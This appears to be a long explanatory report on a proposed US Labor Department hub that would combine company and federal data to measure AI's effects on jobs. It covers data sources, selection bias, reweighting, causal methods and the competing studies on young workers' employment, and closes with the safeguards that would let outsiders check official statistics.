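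Lightcast's data cover the wording of job advertisements as well as their number. HRD's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* reports that US postings requiring AI skills grew 144% in the year to April 2026, according to a dashboard that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, built with these data. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting level. If such postings had been 1% of the total and the total had stayed the same, they would now be about 2.4%. The rise also doesn't show that employers created jobs, because an accounting firm, for example, can add a line about AI to the advertisement it runs every year.

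Vacancies and advertisements don't match exactly, either. An employer may post one advertisement for 20 identical jobs, leave it up after filling them, or hire through personal contacts without advertising.

Online profiles can show who joined and left a firm. Revelio Labs, a data company that was not on the July list, combines public profiles with job postings. Its data include monthly figures on workers entering and leaving each firm, according to *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025). LinkedIn's published tracker of AI adoption and skills is only quarterly, according to Cisco's *AI Workforce Consortium* page. A consultant is more likely than a lorry driver to keep a profile, and people who lose their jobs may not update theirs for months.

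### Payroll and personnel records

Payroll software records whom a firm pays and how much, so it can show a job loss by the next payday. UKG sells payroll, personnel and workforce management software. If its records include hours, they could show whether a call centre had cut jobs or only cut shifts, which most state wage records can't.

Payroll companies' records cover only the firms that buy their software. If a firm with 400 employees moves to another provider, 400 people disappear from the first provider's data as though they had lost their jobs. Analysts can solve this by following only firms that remain clients throughout the study period, but then they miss new businesses and many that close.

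Job titles are also hard to compare across companies. One company's "customer happiness associate" may do the same work as another's "call handler", so someone has to assign both to the same official occupation. Payroll records don't normally show whether a worker uses AI, so researchers have to get that information elsewhere.

### Business spending

Ramp handles company cards and bill payments, so it can see when a customer buys AI. In July 2026, 56% of the businesses in its data paid for AI tools, while 22% of those in the Census Bureau's survey reported using AI, according to TechInformed. Ramp's quarterly report draws on more than 70,000 businesses.

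The Census Bureau's figure counts firms that use AI, including free chatbots, while Ramp's counts firms that pay for AI, even if nobody uses the subscription. The figures also cover different businesses. Ramp acknowledges that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer, and that its customers tend to be fast-growing and "tech-forward".

Firm size alone can't explain the gap. Even if all of Ramp's customers had at least 250 employees, the Census Bureau's data for firms of that size would imply an adoption rate of about 41%, 15 percentage points below Ramp's. The rest must come from other differences between the businesses or from how each source defines adoption.

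Ramp updates its index monthly, but the early figures can change. It first reported that the top 1% of AI adopters spent $7,401 per employee in July, then raised this about 8% to $7,976 after late transactions came in. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) then reported a 9.7% fall to $7,205 in August, and suggested summer holidays and lower AI prices as possible reasons. If late transactions raise the August figure by another 8%, the fall will shrink to less than 3%. A hub that publishes quickly would need to show these revisions, or readers could easily mistake missing transactions for a change in the economy.

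### Staffing firms and large employers

Randstad and ManpowerGroup probably know which temporary workers their clients request, what those workers earn and how long they stay. A change in demand could appear early in these records, because a firm can usually end a temporary placement faster than a permanent job. But a drop in requests for temporary clerks might mean that clients need fewer clerks or that they have hired permanent ones. ManpowerGroup also publishes a quarterly survey of employers' hiring plans, but employers may not hire as planned.

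A large employer could supply the most detail. Walmart, for example, may be able to show which stores introduced an AI tool, how their staffing changed and whether the affected workers moved to other jobs in the company. That evidence would be valuable for understanding Walmart, but much less useful for understanding a family grocer with six employees, who can't move anyone to another department.

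Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), companies commit to giving its AI Economics Institute aggregated data on AI adoption, which may include examples of how they use AI. It is unknown whether American companies will supply more detailed data.

### Selection bias and reweighting

Selection bias occurs when the firms or people in a dataset differ from everyone else in a way that affects the result, as Ramp's technology-minded customers do. Voluntary sharing can make the problem worse. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation, warns in its *Policy Backgrounder* that firms with more sensitive effects on their workers may decline to take part. The hub would then under-represent the firms where AI had done the most damage.

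Reweighting corrects one part of the bias by giving each group its true share of the population:

corrected rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × rate in the group's data)

Each firm's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the data. In an invented example, a payments company has records on 1,000 firms that are its customers. Only 30% of them are small, while in the whole economy 90% of firms are small and 10% are large.

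| Invented group | Share of all firms | Firms in the data | Firms that use AI | Weight per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 300 | 60 (20%) | 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 |
| Large | 10% | 700 | 350 (50%) | 0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.14 |

Without reweighting, 410 of the 1,000 firms use AI, or 41%. The corrected rate is (0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 23%. The unweighted rate is 18 percentage points higher because the data include too many large firms.

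The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because most of it now depends on 300 small firms. If the firms were random samples of their groups, the margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points either way to about 4.

The 23% describes firms. Weighting by employment instead would move the figure towards the large firms' 50%.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Now suppose that the company's small customers are unusually keen on technology, so that 20% of them use AI, compared with only 12% of all small firms. The true rate is then (0.9 × 12%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 15.8%, and the corrected figure of 23% is still about seven points too high. Having ten times as many customers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. Researchers can't detect the error from the company's own data. They would need a survey of all small firms.

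Reweighting also cannot represent a group that is entirely absent. If the data contain no self-employed workers, there are no answers from them to weight more heavily.

Yin and Ogut applied the method to AI usage data. A score that combined Claude conversations with ratings of what AI can do originally ranked statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations. After the correction, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest. The correction also shrank the score's estimated link between exposure and lower employment by 93%. For a score based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the overall workforce, the link shrank by 42%.

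The new ranking needs some caution too. It gives each occupation a weight based on its share of employment, so cashiers rank high partly because there are so many of them. With a score made only of conversation shares, the correction would remove all information about AI:

conversation share ÷ (conversation share ÷ employment share) = employment share

The accountants who use Claude may also use it for different tasks from those a typical accountant spends the day on. Yin and Ogut can't correct for this, because no representative data show how workers divide their AI use among O*NET tasks. They treat the original and corrected results as the ends of a range. The true value lies in that range only if selection within occupations pushes the result in the same direction as selection between them, an assumption they could not test directly.

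Workers missing from the logs tend to have less money and education. Claude's consumer conversations lean towards occupations with high wages and many graduates, and away from those with more disabled or Black workers. Yin and Ogut find that jobs in personal care, food preparation and building maintenance are often both economically vulnerable and hard to see in the data. A low usage score for cleaners may mean that AI can't do much of the work, or that few cleaners use Claude.

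### Two ways to join company and federal data

The simpler way is to join the data by occupation. For customer service representatives, for example, a researcher matches a developer's AI usage score with employment figures from a federal survey, then does the same for other occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes how Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen merged exposure measures with ADP's payroll records in much the same way.

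The hub could begin by using public figures to compare AI use and employment by occupation, which requires no company or worker names. This would show whether employment is falling faster in occupations where people use AI more, but it would hide differences between employers. If one call centre with 1,000 representatives adopts AI and shrinks to 900, while another of the same size does not adopt it and grows to 1,100, their combined total is still 2,000 and the data would show no change.

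Matching the data can also leave people out. Half of Yin and Ogut's ten exposure measures used different occupation codes from their federal survey data, and only 65.9% of the survey's records remained after they converted the codes. Of the workers whose records remained, 31% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 47% of those whose records were lost. The hub would need to use common codes, or at least publish how many records it had lost.

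Joining records firm by firm would let a researcher tell the two call centres apart. The researcher needs each firm's name or another identifier in both datasets, and can then compare firms that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Ramp has linked its spending data to Revelio Labs' workforce records for 21,559 US firms. According to TechInformed, firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by 10% in the two years after adoption, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no statistically significant change.

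Unlike occupation totals, the linked records also showed that adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms before they adopted AI. Their later growth may therefore have had little to do with AI.

If the Census Bureau could link Ramp's customers to their answers in its business survey, it could also find out why the two adoption rates differ so much. The definitions would be responsible if the firms' answers differed from Ramp's records, but if they matched, the gap would come from which firms choose to use Ramp.

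Even linking data by firm would not show which employees used AI. If a partner supplied only company-wide or industry totals, the hub could do less, because nobody can match an industry total to an individual firm's payroll. Firm-level records also raise harder confidentiality questions. It is not known whether or how the department will link the data.

### The GovAI and Foundation for American Innovation proposal

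In December 2025, two outside organisations suggested how the hub could combine these sources. GovAI, which researches AI governance, and the Foundation for American Innovation proposed four steps:

1. **AI usage data:** The hub would make agreements with AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google. They would supply anonymised usage statistics in a standard form that researchers could link to employment, earnings and hiring in each occupation.
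2. **Payroll and hiring data:** Firms such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed would share data on employment, wages, hiring trends and demand for skills. The hub would make these available to researchers and allow them to link the data to AI usage.
3. **Federal surveys:** The hub would support AI questions in the household survey and in the Annual Integrated Economic Survey of businesses, and the Census Bureau would continue its existing AI supplement.
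4. **Analysis and forecasts:** A small, voluntary committee of independent experts would study the linked data. It would produce regular reports and forecasts for the Labor Department, other agencies, congressional committees and the public.

Under the proposal, the hub would store the data from the first three steps in one secure place. Researchers could study how AI use in an occupation relates to wages, hiring or turnover among different kinds of workers. The published outline favours linking by occupation, at least for AI usage, so this linking alone would not distinguish the two call centres.

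Six of the ten companies that the proposal names were on the department's July list of founding partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, LinkedIn and Indeed. Anthropic, xAI, ADP and Revelio Labs were not. The proposal is not the department's plan, and no public document shows that it influenced the list. Anyone seriously trying to recruit companies with this sort of data would probably have started with many of the same names.

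In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation said that private data are often inaccessible and that providers define them inconsistently. It suggested that the hub support common standards for AI usage, employment and wage data. Without such standards, one partner could count conversations, another subscriptions and a third employees with an account, and all three could report the result as "AI adoption". The department has not said whether its partners must use the same definitions, or whether it will appoint an expert committee.

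## Can these data show that AI caused a change in jobs?

These data alone cannot show that AI caused a change in jobs. Even if the hub matched every company's records with federal data, researchers would see only what happened to jobs after AI arrived, not what would have happened without it. The best US evidence so far comes from payroll records, which show young workers falling behind in occupations highly exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

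Suppose call centres hire fewer representatives than they did a year ago. AI may have taken over the simple calls, higher interest rates may have led the centres' clients to cut spending, or the centres may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Hiring falls in all three cases, so the fall alone can't show which explanation is right. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others only partly helps, because the exposed occupations also tend to have more graduates, higher pay and more work from home.

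### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period:

estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented group | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed occupations | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
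| Young workers in less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |

The estimated effect is −10% − 5% = −15 percentage points. If the exposed occupations had also grown 5%, like the others, they would have 1,050 jobs instead of 900, so this method's estimate of the jobs lost to AI is 150.

Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If a weak economy took another three points off each, the changes would be −13% and +2%, and the difference would still be −15 points. But the estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. For example, higher interest rates alone might have cut the exposed group to 920 jobs without affecting the other group. The table would look the same, but AI would have eliminated 20 jobs and interest rates the other 130.

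Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups were already diverging before AI arrived. If so, the groups probably would not have moved alike afterwards, even without AI. Researchers can also adjust for other differences between occupations, or check whether the gap appears among workers whom AI should affect less.

### The Stanford study of payroll records

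Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, researchers at Stanford University, have made the best-known comparison of this kind. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP's payroll service continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much language models could help with each occupation's tasks, using scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. About 30% of the records have no job title, and the researchers fill in the title from the same worker's other months where possible.

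The main estimate has risen with each version. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In November, they raised the estimate to 16%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives the latest figure, a 19% shortfall relative to similarly aged workers in less exposed occupations.

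These three figures don't form a series. The two from 2025 came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm, whereas the 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

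Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, so it widened by four percentage points, not six, in eleven months.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Young workers are falling behind mainly because firms hire fewer of them. Dismissals and resignations don't explain the gap, because young workers in highly exposed jobs now leave less often than before, and their departure rate has fallen at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed jobs. Base pay has changed little, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

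The most suggestive evidence that AI is a cause comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where handing over tasks was more common, by roughly 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). The link was weaker for older workers, and there was no such decline where collaborative use was more common. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But the occupations where people hand over the most tasks may also be losing junior jobs for other reasons, and the classification covers only Claude users.

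### What the controls do to the estimate

A control adjusts the comparison for a difference between occupations other than their exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several controls, using firms with records back to 2018. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth.

| Control | Gap in percentage points |
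|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Availability of remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three together | −8 |

With all three controls, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education control accounts for nearly all of the reduction. If graduates' prospects worsened for some unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, this control removes a bias and 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at the kind of work graduates do, which relies on textbook knowledge. In that case the control removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer. The researchers treat the two figures as a range.

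Education can't easily explain the whole split, because a similar one appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. But graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data contain hardly any graduate jobs with low exposure to compare with the exposed ones.

The model that removes firm-wide changes has also become less reliable. When the researchers applied their first version's sample rules to the current data, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth was about 5%, less than half the original estimate and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated decline in the next fifth was still about 12%. The researchers had improved how they match job titles to occupations since the first version, and the firm-level estimates proved sensitive to such changes.

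The result also may not hold outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large annual federal survey of households, it was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Recent changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of the disagreement. Some young workers may also have found jobs at small or new firms that ADP's data rarely include. The 19% figure applies to a large group of mostly bigger employers, and the national figure could be much smaller.

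### Did the slowdown begin before ChatGPT?

The timing of the decline suggests that AI did not cause all of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that US job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates that March. By June 2023, almost half of the Stanford team's reported decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Iscenko and Curto Millet doubt that firms could have reorganised so quickly around a new and unreliable chatbot, and OpenAI didn't launch a business version until August 2023. Both authors work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with access to Lightcast's data can check the dates.

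They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, if employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. The 26–29 group stays the same size because the workers who turn 26 replace those who turn 30.

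Hiring has been weak across the economy, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) treats this as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. But ageing can explain the Stanford result only if the slowdown hurt exposed occupations more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than normal ageing would explain. They find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where workers in exposed and unexposed occupations start at more similar ages.

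In occupations exposed to AI, the risk of claiming unemployment benefits also began rising in early 2022. It levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when one would expect AI to have made it worse. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment in 22 broad groups of occupations. The paper also used LinkedIn profiles to show that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT.

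The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about hiring. Tucker used administrative data that link workers to employers, and compared industries within each state. Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment in those industries fell 12% over the next ten quarters, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Some of the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic, but Tucker still found a sudden drop at the release date when comparing young workers with older ones in the same industries.

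An early slowdown proves that something other than ChatGPT also contributed. AI could still have had an effect later, and the Stanford gap was still widening in June 2026. The speed of the drop in Tucker's data is hard to explain, because few firms could have put a chatbot to serious use within weeks. Managers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or another shock may have hit the same industries at about that time.

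### Testing the rival explanations

Interest rates are the alternative explanation that best fits the timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance or professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Frank and colleagues find that exposed workers' unemployment risk moved with the Federal Reserve's rate. Once they allow for this, the additional change after ChatGPT's release is no longer significant. But rates began to rise only eight months before the release and then stayed high, so a model has little information to separate the effect of rates from that of AI.

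The Stanford team also examined which occupations past rate rises had hurt most. These tended to be jobs with low AI exposure, such as construction, and adjusting for sensitivity to rates left the 18-point gap unchanged. However, the sensitivity measure relies on data from before 2020 and may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025. Rate rises seem most likely to have played a partial role, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

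Post-pandemic overhiring would explain a fall back to normal. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the rise by around November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. Employers can overcorrect, but more than three years is a long time for an overcorrection to continue.

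A tax change that took effect in 2022 has had less scrutiny as a possible cause. It stopped US companies from immediately deducting research costs, including software development costs, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this indirectly by leaving out computer occupations and, separately, technology firms. The results barely changed, so the tax rule can't explain much of the decline in occupations such as customer service, but it could still explain part of the decline among programmers.

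The evidence on offshoring is also indirect. Work that people can do from home is usually easier to move abroad, so the Stanford team looked separately at occupations that can't be done remotely. Among these, young workers in the occupations more exposed to AI still fared worse. But the classification the team used counts bookkeeping clerks as unable to work remotely, although companies do send bookkeeping overseas. Data on where each employer added and cut staff would be a much better test.

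Remote work may be the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI. Junior employees need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and by how often job advertisements offered remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the rankings were identical).

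A one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall in the junior share of new hires of 1.3 percentage points when AI exposure was considered alone, and 0.4 points when remote work was included. The figure for remote work changed less, from 1.7 points alone to 1.4 with AI exposure included.

The Stanford team ran nearly the same test on ADP's records and got the opposite result. When they included remote work, the fall linked to AI exposure by 2025 grew from 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the fall linked to remote work disappeared. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler identified junior hires from job titles and career histories, whereas the Stanford team used age. Only Lambert and Schindler would count a 35-year-old who starts over as a junior programmer.

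AI and remote work may also act together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to automate. If so, it would make little sense to divide the decline neatly between the two causes.

### Which findings really conflict?

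Several of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies measure different things. The Stanford team found both the 19% gap and no widespread job losses in the same data. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%.

Rough arithmetic shows how both can be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among those workers would lower total employment by at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6%. A study of all workers could easily miss a fall that small. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, one of the Stanford authors, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the household survey. That result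 is compatible with a large fall in entry-level hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to the other groups in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But a graduate who settles for work in a café counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay flat while entry-level office jobs disappear. The study also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had already raised graduates' unemployment in 2024 and 2025, the baseline would include part of the effect.

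| Source | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment, ages 22–25, by occupation | 19% gap by June 2026 |
| Tucker | Hiring and employment, ages 22–24, by industry | Employment down 12% in the most exposed industries |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Job advertisements | Decline began in spring 2022 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs | Deterioration began before ChatGPT |
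| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires | Remote work predicts the fall better than AI exposure |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates' unemployment | No significant rise in summer 2026 |

The unemployment claims don't contradict the Stanford result either, because people who have never been hired usually can't claim benefits. The studies do disagree, however, about remote work and about whether junior jobs suffered more than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's own seniority labels for US jobs and found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Lambert and Schindler also used Lightcast's data, but they relied on stated years of experience and covered four countries. They found that the share of advertisements asking for three years' experience or less fell more in exposed occupations, at least before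 they accounted for remote work.

### Exposure scores and actual adoption

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure scores, and employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% each time. This agreement is only weak evidence that AI is responsible, because most of the scores rate similar office jobs highly and all of them would pick up the same effect of remote work or education.

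The answer also depends on how the scores are built. Scores based on handing tasks to Claude predict falling employment for young workers, while scores based on working alongside it do not. Yin and Ogut found that correcting a score for who uses Claude can remove most of its link with lower employment. Broad categories can also hide differences between jobs. Frank and colleagues group customer service representatives with other office support staff, and Tucker's industry scores are the same for a bank's cashiers and its programmers.

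Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not add that information because ADP had made its clients anonymous. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there used Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with heavy use may well differ from the rest in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

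Firm-level data on adoption would fill this gap, and a few researchers already have some. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified US adopters from job ads for staff to introduce generative AI. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to senior employment, mainly because hiring slowed, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. The same review describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main driver of the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports difference-in-differences estimates based on employers' AI policies that rule out effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1%, though these measures would not capture young people whom firms never hired.

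Adoption data have their own problem because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Ramp's adopters were already growing faster than other firms, which would make AI look good for jobs. A struggling firm might instead buy AI as part of a plan to cut costs, and AI would then appear to cause job cuts that were coming anyway. Some firms may also stop hiring months before they buy AI because they expect to use it, so part of the effect falls in the "before" period.

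Competition can also distort the comparison group. Suppose two rival call centres each have 1,000 staff. One adopts AI, wins contracts from the other and keeps all its staff, while the other shrinks to 900. Comparing the two would suggest that AI raised employment growth by 10 percentage points, although the rival lost 100 jobs and neither firm added any.

### The comparison that linked data would allow

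If the hub could link payroll records to the date when each employer began using AI for customer service, researchers could compare young representatives at those firms with young representatives at similar firms that had not yet started. The firms would need to match in industry, size, location, earlier growth and use of remote work. The researchers could then make the same comparison for older representatives and subtract it. These figures are invented:

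| Invented change in headcount over two years | Firms that adopted AI | Similar firms that had not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives aged 22–25 | −12% | −5% | −7 points |
| Representatives aged 35–49 | −1% | +1% | −2 points |

The estimated effect on young workers relative to older ones is −7 − (−2) = −5 percentage points. Comparing people in the same occupation removes much of the effect of interest rates, education and the general hiring slump, if these affected both sets of firms alike. Subtracting the older workers' difference removes the effect of anything that made adopting firms add or cut workers of every age. But if AI also replaced older representatives, the subtraction would hide that part of its effect, so the researchers should publish both rows.

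The estimate would still be wrong if adopting firms had other reasons to stop hiring juniors, such as closing a training scheme at the same time. Introducing AI in stages within one company would give stronger evidence. If an employer picked half of its call centres by lottery to get an AI tool in January and gave it to the rest the following January, the later centres would show fairly well what would have happened at the earlier ones without it. Even ordering the centres by when their old software contracts expired would be better than starting with the busiest or weakest.

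For either comparison, the hub would need each worker's age and occupation, an identifier for the employer or workplace, and a record of when AI use began there and for what work. It is unknown whether any founding partner has agreed to supply all of these.

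## Could the public trust and check the hub's findings?

Under the terms disclosed so far, nobody outside the hub could check its findings. Keith Sonderling has promised to make them public, but the department has not explained how it will calculate them, when it will publish them, who must approve them or whether outside researchers may see the data. Federal statistical agencies have rules on most of these points, but it is unclear whether those rules would cover the hub.

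### What makes an official statistic checkable

To check the hub's findings, readers would first need to know its method. The Stanford team published its estimate for young workers both with and without controls, so readers can judge which is more convincing. If a hub with the same data published only one figure and no method, its choice of controls could more than double the apparent effect of AI.

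The timing of a release can mislead the public even when every number is right. If an agency announces in January that it will publish on a particular day in October, people will notice if officials hold back a bad figure until after a November election. The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a public calendar of release dates and a list of errata, and the menu on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) page links to both.

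People who stand to gain or lose politically from a number should not choose the method behind it. At BLS, career staff produce the figures and the commissioner is the only political appointee. Brett Matsumoto, who became commissioner in August, promised senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. He also promised to tell the public about each change ahead of time and publish the research behind it (Matsumoto, 2026, *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto*).

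Outsiders with access to the underlying records can repeat a calculation and try it another way. Researchers can apply to use some confidential federal records in secure facilities, where staff check the results before researchers can take them out.

BLS revises each month's payroll figure as employers send in late answers. A public record of the old and new figures also lets readers check how large the errors usually are and whether the first figures tend to be too high or too low.

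### The rules for statistical agencies

Directives from the White House Office of Management and Budget require agencies to announce the dates of major economic releases in advance and to limit who may see the figures early. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 makes statistical agencies responsible for producing accurate, objective statistics and for protecting the trust of those who supply information. A 2024 regulation, usually called the Trust Regulation, adds duties for their parent departments. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the agencies for the American Statistical Association, quotes the requirement that a department give its statistical agency "sufficient autonomy to maintain its own standards" for data quality.

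The 2018 act also contains the main confidentiality law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. It covers information that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistical purposes. The agency may use that information only for statistics, and needs the supplier's consent to disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose. An employee who knowingly breaks this rule can face five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

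The restriction on use matters because the Labor Department also enforces labour law. If a payroll company gave BLS records of hours and pay under such a pledge, and the records suggested that a client had underpaid overtime, BLS could count the client's workers in its statistics but could not give the client's name to the department's wage investigators. Without that assurance, few companies would want to share detailed records.

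### Would those rules bind the hub?

These protections would apply to the hub's three statistical partners, because BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis are all among the 13 principal federal statistical agencies that Pierson and colleagues list. The list does not include the hub or the offices of the labor secretary and the chief innovation officer, who have made most of the statements about it. The usual protections would apply if BLS received the companies' data and produced the findings, but most of them probably would not if the department's leadership did so.

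Confidentiality is less clear-cut, because the law's protection depends on whether an agency pledged confidentiality and why it collected the data. Agencies other than statistical ones can also make that pledge. The department's memorandums with companies may include such a pledge, but nobody has published their text. Other laws protect trade secrets and personal records in any federal office, but they do not limit the use of those records to statistics.

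The department's leadership must follow federal guidelines under the Information Quality Act of 2000. These let people ask an agency to correct information it has published, and call for enough openness about influential statistics that a qualified outsider could reproduce them. When privacy or trade secrets prevent this, the agency is supposed to test its results especially rigorously and describe the tests. The hub could meet that standard without releasing any payroll records, but the guidelines don't set a release calendar or keep political officials away from the draft.

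| What outsiders need | BLS | The hub |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | None public |
| Release dates fixed in advance | Yes | None public |
| Separation from political officials | Career staff produce the figures | Approval process unknown |
| Access for researchers | By application, for some data | Unknown |
| Record of revisions and errors | Yes | Unknown |

The department coordinated with the White House on the launch, which may have involved only agreeing on a date and a guest list. No public evidence shows that the White House has chosen or edited results, but outsiders can't rule it out because the hub's page on ai.gov, a White House site, has no information about methods, release dates or approval.

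Even the formal rules work only if departments follow them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the methods that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to protect confidentiality. Pierson and colleagues think the order directly undermines the authority that the 2018 act and the Trust Regulation give those agencies.

### Companies choose what to share

Many founding partners have a commercial interest in the findings. OpenAI sells AI models, so it could face regulation if the findings showed that AI was destroying jobs, and customers could be put off if they showed that AI changed nothing. Staffing firms could profit from a reported shortage of workers with AI skills, and training companies from a reported need to retrain. These interests favor different findings, which makes it hard to correct for them.

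As far as outsiders know, partners can also stop sharing data. In an invented example, ten staffing firms of equal size supply data on temporary clerks. Placements fall 1% at eight of the firms and 16% at the other two, so the average fall is 4%. If those two firms dislike the publicity and withdraw, the next report will show a fall of 1%, although nothing in the economy has changed. To keep its partners, the department might also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them.

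The best argument for using voluntary data is that the hub may not be able to get anything else soon, since compulsory disclosure would probably need a new law. Statistical agencies also depend on cooperation, and the business survey on AI is voluntary. Official statistics already use private data. Before becoming commissioner, Matsumoto worked on using insurance claims data in BLS's medical price indexes to replace prices collected in the traditional way.

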